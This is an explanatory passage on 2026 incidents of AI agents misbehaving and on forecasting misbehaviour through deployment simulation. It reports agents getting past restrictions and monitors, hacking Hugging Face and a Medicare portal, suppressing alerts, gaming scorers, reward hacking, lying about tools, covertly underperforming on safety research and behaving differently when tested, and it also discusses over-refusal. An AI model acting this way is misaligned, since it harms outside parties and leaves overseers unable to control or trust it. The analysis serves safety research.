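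Users' reports would be a poor substitute for such a study, because users are more likely to report cheating that is easy to see. A missing file is obvious, but a programmer who sees that every test has passed may never read the code. The leap-year function with its four stored answers could go unnoticed until somebody needed a date in February 2028.

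## What did long-running agents do in 2026 that tests had not shown?

By 2026, OpenAI had agents that could work on one problem for hours or days without help. The long sessions that help an agent solve hard problems also give it more chances to do something nobody wanted. Several of OpenAI's agents got around their restrictions that year.

### Failures in internal use at OpenAI

In May 2026, OpenAI announced that an unreleased model had disproved a conjecture in geometry. The company had designed the model to work alone for very long periods and let some employees use it under monitoring. On 20 July, OpenAI reported that the model had misbehaved in ways that its existing tests had not captured. Earlier models usually stopped at a restriction and went back to the user, but this one often kept trying and sometimes found a way around. Mowshowitz blames the training, in which OpenAI taught the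 model not to give up, for leading it to treat its restrictions as obstacles to overcome.

In one example, the model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service, but the contest's instructions were to submit them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour getting past the barriers to outside access and then submitted its work. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method. Six later record-setting entries cited it, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The leak did no obvious harm, but OpenAI could not undo it by pausing the model.

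In another case, the model tried to obtain private solutions that other systems had submitted to the problem it was working on. An automatic check blocked the attempt, and the model found a way to continue that the check would not recognise. It told the user what it was doing. OpenAI's safeguards had checked actions one at a time, and each step could seem acceptable even though nobody would have approved the result.

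OpenAI paused access and wrote new tests based on the failures. It also trained the model to remember its instructions better in long sessions, where its models had tended to lose track of them. A new monitor reviews the whole session and can pause it and alert the user. To check the new safeguards, OpenAI replayed a small set of tasks in which the model had misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more misbehavior than before, and the company judged everything they missed to be of low severity. One miss was a command that would have stopped every program the model was able to stop on that machine. The command did no damage, but only because it timed out. OpenAI then restored limited access and reported no serious evasion of the safeguards over the next several weeks.

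### What the episode shows about public release

OpenAI wrote that the experience had "reinforced the value of iterative deployment". Only employees had used this model, which made it easy to pause. As with the company's early trials of GPT-3, the evidence therefore supports limited use under close monitoring rather than public release.

The contest example arose during an internal evaluation, so it doesn't show that use, even within OpenAI, revealed something tests had missed. The evaluation was probably meant to measure the model's research ability rather than its obedience, so OpenAI found the failure by accident, but still through a test. OpenAI also acknowledged that evaluations designed for shorter tasks may miss what happens in longer ones. A developer can work out before anyone uses a model that a ten-minute test can't show what the model does after being stuck for an hour.

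Internal use offers things that are hard to build into a test, such as real projects, connections to colleagues' machines, and employees who notice when something looks wrong. But it reveals problems only in the tasks those employees use the model for, so engineers asking for help with code won't learn much about how it treats a lonely teenager. OpenAI didn't publish how many employees took part, how many sessions they ran or how many went wrong, so outsiders can't judge whether longer tests would have found the same failures.

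### The attack on Hugging Face

On the day it published this account, OpenAI found evidence that, during a test, its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's technical report of 26 August identified the test as ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure how well a model can find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI had turned off some safeguards to see the models' full abilities and relied on isolation from the internet to keep the test safe. An unreleased research model did most of the damage, and agents running GPT-5.6 Sol without its usual safeguards also took part. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the research model was comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, so its size alone doesn't explain what happened.

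METR and Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies how to control AI systems, sent three people to investigate at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) report that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of the agents joined the attack. Their written reasoning showed that they recognised it as unethical and outside their task, but they joined because they expected it to help the group cheat and because they were generally inclined to help one another.

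Wijk and colleagues think the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked in order to fool it. OpenAI's report puts more emphasis on the agents' search for ready-made solutions. The difference matters for prevention, because hiding the solutions would not stop an agent that is trying to fool the scorer.

Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any model, and these made up 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were more likely to join the board when OpenAI let them work for longer. OpenAI later found that training had rewarded similar workarounds in the research model, which probed its surroundings more often as training went on.

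Hugging Face noticed the attack first and disclosed it on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether its data was affected. OpenAI received an alert about suspicious activity on its own systems on 19 July and connected the two incidents on 20 July.

OpenAI had seen earlier signs. In late May, an internal team noticed an agent using an earlier message board and reaching the internet against the rules. On 27 June, a security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July, after a shared software service crashed, responders discovered that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI took the service offline, made some repairs and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. By the next evening, agents had a new message board. Incident-response leaders had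 not grasped the importance of the old one. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on others.

The problem had therefore been appearing in OpenAI's training runs and tests for about two months. The company had watched its employees' use of coding agents more closely than its research runs, and it had removed some of the usual safeguards from those runs. Its reassuring statement of 20 July covered internal use of one model and did not show that the company's testing was safe.

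Public use might never have revealed this behaviour. In preliminary experiments after the attack, OpenAI found that the models' tendency to attack outside systems could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. Nobody outside OpenAI has confirmed the figure, and the company has an interest in showing that its products are safe. If the figure is roughly right, customers would have been much less likely than testers to see such an attack.

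The independent investigation did not check OpenAI's account of the earlier signs. It mostly covered 7 to 13 July and left out the training incidents. The Decoder reports that METR has since called for investigations in which outsiders can run the models and search the training data for similar incidents.

### Access to an Australian Medicare portal

Three weeks before the Hugging Face attack, on 18 June US time, another OpenAI agent gained access to a government statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The agent was researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* describes how it retrieved non-public data after failing to get the data it was looking for from another agency. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

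The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026) reports that OpenAI said this also happened during a test, in which it was evaluating an unreleased model. Information Age describes an internal agent without the usual safeguards of public models. The two descriptions are compatible, since looking up a country's medical spending is a plausible test question. But the website was real, and its owners bore the risk without knowing about the test.

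Nobody noticed the incident until OpenAI searched its old records after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had documented it by 12 August, and on 10 September it emailed the responsible agency at an address for security tips from the public. The agency's staff saw the message a day later and confirmed the weakness on 15 September.

At a parliamentary hearing in October, Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed that the breach might never have become known without the company's email. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI had by then told more than 100 organisations about incidents involving its agents. It was spending over $500,000 a day searching about 50 petabytes of data. OpenAI could have found the Medicare incident in June if it had examined these records as it made them.

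In another case, OpenAI's agents turned a disused German-language wiki into a forum for swapping tips on avoiding the company's restrictions. According to Insurance Business' *Whoops, we did it again*, OpenAI's monitoring missed this, and two independent researchers found two months of activity. OpenAI then promised a system for reporting such incidents. *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* (Forlini, 2026) covered the first six reports on 17 September.

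### What theorists had predicted

In 2008, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced systems would develop similar habits whatever their goals. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, and a system can't reach its goal if someone switches it off. An advanced system would therefore try to acquire resources and resist shutdown unless its designers prevented it. His example was a chess-playing robot that, without special precautions, would try to break into other machines.

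This described the general mechanism eighteen years earlier. The agents attacked Hugging Face to get a passing score, not out of a grudge against the company. The company seemed to have something useful, and its security was in the way.

Omohundro did not say when this would happen or how capable a system would have to be. He described an idealised agent that consistently pursues one goal, and nothing in his argument implied that the trouble would start when language models received impossible tasks by mistake. He also expected agents to protect themselves, but some of the ExploitGym agents ran experiments that could ruin their own chances, because the results would help the others. An agent that cares about the group's success might reasonably do that, but nobody could have predicted it from an argument about a single agent.

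Omohundro also expected rational systems to avoid fooling their own measure of success, because they would want to actually succeed. The ExploitGym agents put a great deal of effort into faking success. That contradicts him if their goal was to solve the tasks, but not if it was to get a high score, since a successful fake would have achieved that.

Cotra, who had written about deceptive AI since 2021 and helped investigate the attack, called it "an absolutely wild incident" on the blog Planned Obsolescence and said some of it had surprised her. But when California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November, he called the attack "the predictable result" of a culture that put growth ahead of safety, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that every major AI developer had identified the same challenge.

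Bonta also alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored the signs in its own tests, so his case doesn't depend on foresight from 2008. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face* reports his claim that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 incidents in which it lost control of agents, but had told investigators about more than 80. Not all of the incidents were successful attacks, and no court has tested the allegations.

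### Discoveries since September

OpenAI now seems to notice such incidents sooner. Kwon told the Australian inquiry that the company monitors models as they work during training, and that an alarm goes off if they misuse the internet. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that this let OpenAI warn the state of New South Wales about another hack within 48 hours, compared with 12 weeks for the Medicare portal. Stopping an agent can still take longer than detecting it. California alleges that when an agent escaped its restrictions during a training run on 20 September, OpenAI detected this within minutes but that the run continued for another two hours.

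Bonta's lawsuit against OpenAI refers to an October disclosure in which the company said that agents in internal use had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

The clearest example from internal use came in November. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks* quotes OpenAI as saying that its researchers noticed Astra, its new flagship model, doing poor work when they asked for help with safety research. It added unnecessary steps, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that didn't exist. OpenAI's monitors had not flagged this as misbehaviour, and the model's written reasoning usually contained no obvious decision to do the work badly.

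The researchers then built a test from what they had seen. They gave Astra matched coding tasks, describing some as safety research and others as work to make models more capable. It met about 10 percent of the hidden scoring criteria on the safety tasks and about 16 percent on the capability tasks. Marcus Williams, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, said there was no evidence that the model was doing this strategically. He suggested that it may find safety tasks suspicious, since they often involve misbehaving models, but avoid refusing them openly.

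Astra had been on sale since September, but most customers don't do safety research, and a customer who got a mediocre answer would have had little reason to suspect the model of holding back. The researchers could tell because they knew the work well. Redwood Research and the UK's AI Security Institute had already worried that models might sabotage safety research, and had invested in looking for signs of it.

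On 3 December, OpenAI said it now combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and internal use, and with AI agents that search for bad behaviour. РБК-Україна's *OpenAI виявила сліпу зону безпеки ШІ* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI, fixed tests cover only known risks. The company has also arranged for outsiders to look for unknown risks. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes OpenAI's agreements to share access to its systems with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models. Apollo will examine some models that the public can't yet use, and METR will study the company's largest reinforcement learning run.

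## Could better testing before release have found these problems?

In June 2026, OpenAI published a way to test an unreleased model on users' past conversations with an older one. The company calls this deployment simulation and had begun using it alongside its usual tests. If the method works, a developer can find, before release, some of the problems that users would reveal.

### How deployment simulation works

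Suppose someone is planning a holiday with GPT-5.2 and has sent it three messages. OpenAI wants to know how GPT-5.4 would behave in conversations like this one. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes five steps:

1. The researchers choose user messages at random from recent conversations. If they choose the third message here, they keep the conversation up to that point and discard the rest, including GPT-5.2's reply.
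2. GPT-5.4 writes a new reply to the third message, in software that resembles the real ChatGPT.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. The researchers write grading instructions for each known kind of misbehaviour, including any that the audit has just found, and then stop changing them. Another model follows the instructions to mark the replies. The share it flags is the forecast.
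5. After release, the same grader marks a sample of GPT-5.4's real replies, and the researchers compare the results with the forecast.

The last step lets outsiders check whether the developer was right. They can't do this with a score such as GPT-5's 0.052 for sycophancy, because it doesn't predict how often users will encounter sycophancy.

OpenAI tried the method on about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with four releases, from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, in the versions that reason before answering. The researchers removed identifying details and used only conversations from people whose settings allowed it. They left out business accounts, the API, the coding tool Codex and any conversation with an attached file, so the sample probably contains little of the work that law firms and professional programmers do.

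The simulation normally stops after one new reply, because the real user never saw that reply and can't respond to it. The researchers found no meaningful improvement when they simulated more turns in preliminary experiments. But their graders judged only the last reply in each conversation, so this result provides little evidence about faults that build up gradually.

### How accurate the forecasts were

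OpenAI already had a set of difficult test prompts, taken from real conversations in which models had misbehaved. The researchers compared how well these prompts and the simulation predicted changes in nine kinds of forbidden content, such as harassment and help with violent crime, across three model changes. In 13 cases, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of them, and the difficult prompts did so in 7.

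Three of the six cases in which the difficult prompts failed concerned extremism. No model gave an unsafe answer to the extremism prompts, so they could not show any change. In the other three cases, results on the difficult prompts moved in the opposite direction from results in real use. For example, when GPT-5.1 replaced GPT-5, help with violent crime fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 real replies, but unsafe answers to the difficult prompts rose from 1.8 to 4.1 percent.

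A developer can't know before release which rates will change most, so 12 out of 13 overstates how far a developer could trust a forecast. Across all 27 comparisons, the simulation was right 20 times and the difficult prompts 16 times. Most of the forecasts were also retrospective. The researchers finalized only the GPT-5.4 forecasts before looking at the results, and even these included improvements made after the model's release.

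It is harder to predict a rate than a direction. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives a median error of 1.5-fold, so if the true rate was 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or about 6.7. These examples from GPT-5.4 show how much the errors varied:

| Behaviour, per 100,000 replies | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
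|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simplest alternative is to assume that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this no-change forecast in 11 of 20 categories, but it was not better on average by the measure the researchers had chosen in advance. Many rates hardly changed between the two models, which makes the no-change forecast hard to beat. The simulation was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed at least 1.5-fold.

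The average depended heavily on a few common behaviours. Leaving out just the fabricated facts category would have put the simulation ahead, so 20 categories from one release can't settle which forecast is better. OpenAI also could never have learned from the no-change forecast that lying about tools was about to triple, or that the new model had a kind of misbehaviour the old one didn't.

### Calculator hacking

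GPT-5.1 sometimes used its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. The researchers called this calculator hacking and classed it as a form of reward hacking. It was the only significant new misbehaviour they knew of in ChatGPT conversations from the period. Their automated audit detected it when they replayed older conversations through GPT-5.1, so OpenAI could have found it before release.

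This result is encouraging, but the test was fairly easy. Calculator hacking was common in GPT-5.1, and the researchers already knew about it when they ran the audit. They describe the result as limited evidence because it concerns a single behaviour.

The method did much worse with the same behaviour in GPT-5.4. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 replies and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A developer relying on the forecast would have thought the problem had almost disappeared since GPT-5.2, when it had in fact tripled. Bad luck can't explain such a large error, because 200,000 replies would contain about 70 cases at the true rate and only three or four at the forecast rate.

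To find the cause, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4, which would have reproduced the real rates if the simulation had been faithful. It didn't for the categories with the largest errors, so the main problem was the simulated environment rather than a change in what people asked. The researchers suspect they generated the replies with different software from the real product's, which they have since corrected. They estimate that with a perfect copy of ChatGPT, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold.

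Rare failures are harder to catch. OpenAI doesn't expect these experiments to measure anything that happens less than once in 200,000 messages. Extrapolating from more common failures, as Jones and colleagues did, might make it possible to estimate the rates of rarer ones.

### When a model can tell that it is being tested

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a user. To see how recognisable tests are, the researchers had GPT-5.2 read records of its own work and judge whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. It labelled 98.9 to 100 percent of the records from traditional tests as evaluations, compared with 5.38 percent of those from real use and 5.12 percent of those from simulated deployments.

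The tests were often recognizable by their format, such as exam-style questions or requests to produce a file called "solution.py". Many of the false alarms in real traffic involved people trying out the model's abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

A model that can recognise a test when asked may not act on that knowledge, so the researchers also searched GPT-5.2's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend). They found such statements in 26.8 percent of runs on tests for scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers' wishes, and in 0.018 percent of real conversations. GPT-5.2 never mentioned an alignment test in the mathematics and coding tests, even though it could identify nearly all of these as evaluations when asked.

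In March 2026, OpenAI published examples of how this awareness can make a test misleading. A version of o3 still in training was told not to use code for some calculations. In its reasoning, the model considered whether anyone would know if it did, concluded that "they will see I executed code", and decided to obey. A tester who looked only at the outcome would have recorded good behaviour, although the model might have acted differently if it had expected no check.

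The problem has grown with newer models. Transformer, a publication about AI, reported in September 2026 that Astra mentioned much more often than GPT-5.6 Sol that it was being evaluated, and that Apollo Research thought this made its tests of Astra considerably less useful. Replaying ordinary conversations avoids most of the cues that reveal a test. But these conversations rarely give a model the chance to do something dangerous, which is why testers construct artificial situations.

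### Replaying the work of agents

An agent's work is harder to replay because the files and websites it used may have changed. Testing the unreleased model on live systems instead could cause the harm the test is supposed to predict, such as leaking private data.

OpenAI's solution was to have a second model simulate the tools. In an experiment with about 120,000 coding sessions by its own employees, this simulator had access to a record of the original session, a database of past tool responses, and a copy of the code from the time, in which it could run commands. It also had read-only access to network services. The researchers then showed another AI model, acting as a judge, one real and one simulated continuation of each session. The judge mistook the simulated continuation for the real one 11.6 percent of the time when the simulator had none of these resources, and 49.5 percent of the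 time, about what guessing would give, when it had all of them.

OpenAI later assessed Astra partly by simulating more than 54,000 internal coding tasks. Astra received roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). Part of that fall may reflect weaker detection because, according to the card, Astra is also less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, which monitors rely on to recognise some kinds of misbehaviour. This kind of simulation would probably also have missed Astra's poor work on safety research, because OpenAI's monitors did not flag it in real use.

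### What it would have caught

OpenAI has not published a test of deployment simulation on most of the problems that users made famous. The 20 categories it tested include emotional reliance but not sycophancy, over-refusal or prompt injection, so we can only infer how well the method would have worked on these.

Better testing before release should have caught the sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025, because the flattery was common and visible in single replies. OpenAI would have needed either a grader that counted flattery as a fault, which its A/B test lacked, or an audit that found it.

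Replaying old conversations is even better suited to finding over-refusal, because refusals are easy to recognise and old conversations already contain harmless requests. A developer would have to replay those requests through the whole product, including any separate classifier that blocks requests. Anthropic could probably have discovered this way that Claude Fable 5 sometimes blocked the word "hello", unless the fault depended on something unusual in that user's set-up.

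A replay could have measured how often a model invented legal cases if the grader had looked up each citation in a legal database. OpenAI's category for fabricated facts wouldn't have been enough, because it counts only statements that the model's own reasoning indicates are untrue. It would miss a fake case that the model presented without any sign of doubt. A replay also wouldn't have shown that a lawyer was going to file the answer in court without checking it.

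The method can measure replies that encourage emotional reliance, but it predicted their rate poorly for GPT-5.4. OpenAI forecast a slight fall, but the rate rose about two and a half times. Even a perfect forecast of what the chatbot writes would not show how the user's life changes.

Ordinary replay would be close to useless for prompt injection, because old conversations don't contain attacks that nobody had yet written. OpenAI instead uses an automated attacker called GPT-Red. In OpenAI's tests of indirect injection, the share of attacks that failed rose from 96.23 percent to 99.79 percent with Astra. That means about 1 in 476 attacks succeeded, down from about 1 in 27, at least among the kinds of attack GPT-Red can devise.

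Replaying a conversation in a faithful copy of the project could show a coding agent cheating on tests, for example by deleting a test file, but Anthropic found this behaviour earlier and more easily in its training records. Replays could not have predicted the attack on Hugging Face, because replaying separate conversations can't show what hundreds of agents will do together.

### Why it still depends on earlier releases

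Deployment simulation partly supports the developers' claim, since it works best with conversations from people who used an earlier model. OpenAI had no ChatGPT conversations to use in testing the first version of ChatGPT. It did have requests from GPT-3's business customers, but those may have been very different.

Once a company has released one chatbot, however, it can learn a good deal about the next one before releasing it. People asked GPT-5.4 for much the same things as GPT-5.2, so old conversations were a reasonable guide. The researchers warn that this might not hold after a large jump in what models can do. Requests also change with the news and the seasons, and the rate of a typical behaviour varied more during a single model's release than from one model to the next. Using the most recent conversations would probably help.

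Researchers outside the AI companies don't have private conversations to replay. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tested a public substitute called WildChat. It contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024 with people who got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish what they wrote.

The OpenAI researchers replayed about 100,000 of these conversations through recent models. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold for OpenAI's own recent data. Using WildChat, they correctly predicted which of two models would do better on a given behaviour 63.9 percent of the time. Guessing would give 50 percent, so this is useful but far from reliable.

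WildChat conversations also reproduced GPT-5.1's calculator hacking at a rate similar to that in real use, although people had those conversations with much older models. A developer can therefore discover a failure without past examples of it, if ordinary requests provoke it.

The public data worked much less well for behaviours connected with agents, such as lying about tools or promising to work in the background. Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large for these as for the other categories. They validated WildChat only against OpenAI's traffic. WildChat's users were talking to OpenAI's models, so the data may be a poorer guide to how people use another company's chatbot.

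### Trials, simulated users and design reviews

The biggest thing missing from a replay is the user's response. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a user who asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete certain data. The request was ambiguous, and the macro deleted entire rows. The mistake became clear only when the user ran the macro and reported that all their data was gone. In another conversation, ChatGPT ended eight replies in a row by offering to do the obvious next step instead of doing it, though no single reply looked especially bad.

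Sheahan found these cases by having AI models search old conversations for signs that the user's mood was getting worse, then work out whether ChatGPT was responsible. ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's rules for its models in such conversations. This search method would be a bad way to look for sycophancy, though, because a flattered user has no reason to become upset.

Sheahan also writes that "unknown unknowns" inevitably appear only when people use models in the full range of real-world situations. Calculator hacking is a counterexample, because the later simulation she contributed to could have revealed it before release. The Excel case fits her argument better, but finding that problem required a user to run the macro and describe the result, which a few thousand volunteers could also have done before release.

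An opt-in trial would provide those reactions. The developer gives an unreleased model to people who know it is experimental, reads their conversations with permission and asks them what went wrong. But volunteers may not use the model as customers would. WildChat gives some idea of what to expect from free access. In about 67 percent of the conversations that OpenAI sampled, the user wrote no more than two messages, and 3 percent contained only a greeting. A trial with similar use would produce plenty of evidence about first impressions but very little about people who talk to a chatbot every night.

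A paid trial like the month-long one by OpenAI and MIT is better than any collection of old conversations for studying effects that develop slowly, because researchers can ask participants about the rest of their lives.

Simulated users can have long conversations at almost no cost and can play someone who is suicidal or delusional without putting a real person at risk. But as in the earlier experiment that trained a chatbot on simulated ratings, simulations are better at showing that a failure is possible than at estimating how common it is.

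Invented conversations may still be good enough for comparing models. Anthropic's testing tool Petri stages long artificial scenarios to provoke serious misbehaviour. Sheahan and Carroll compared Petri's published scores for 11 models with their own results from WildChat, and the two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models the same way. Sheahan and Carroll aren't sure why. Ordinary mistakes may be a sign of more dangerous tendencies, or Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect ordinary mistakes, in which case a good score would be less reassuring than it appears.

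A design review could have exposed the risk of prompt injection in Bing Chat, and it takes even less work because nobody has to run the model. Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing* reports that agents at OpenAI used an internal software repository as a message board. A design review might also have helped there, since a reviewer who listed every place where one agent could leave text for another would have had a good chance of including the repository.

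Reviewers are less likely to think of everything an agent might do to complete a task. Engadget describes an agent that OpenAI asked to name lakes above a certain size. It found the right answers but couldn't provide the web citation that the task required, so it uploaded its own answer to the internet and cited that. OpenAI discovered this without releasing the model to the public, but the upload still went to the real internet.
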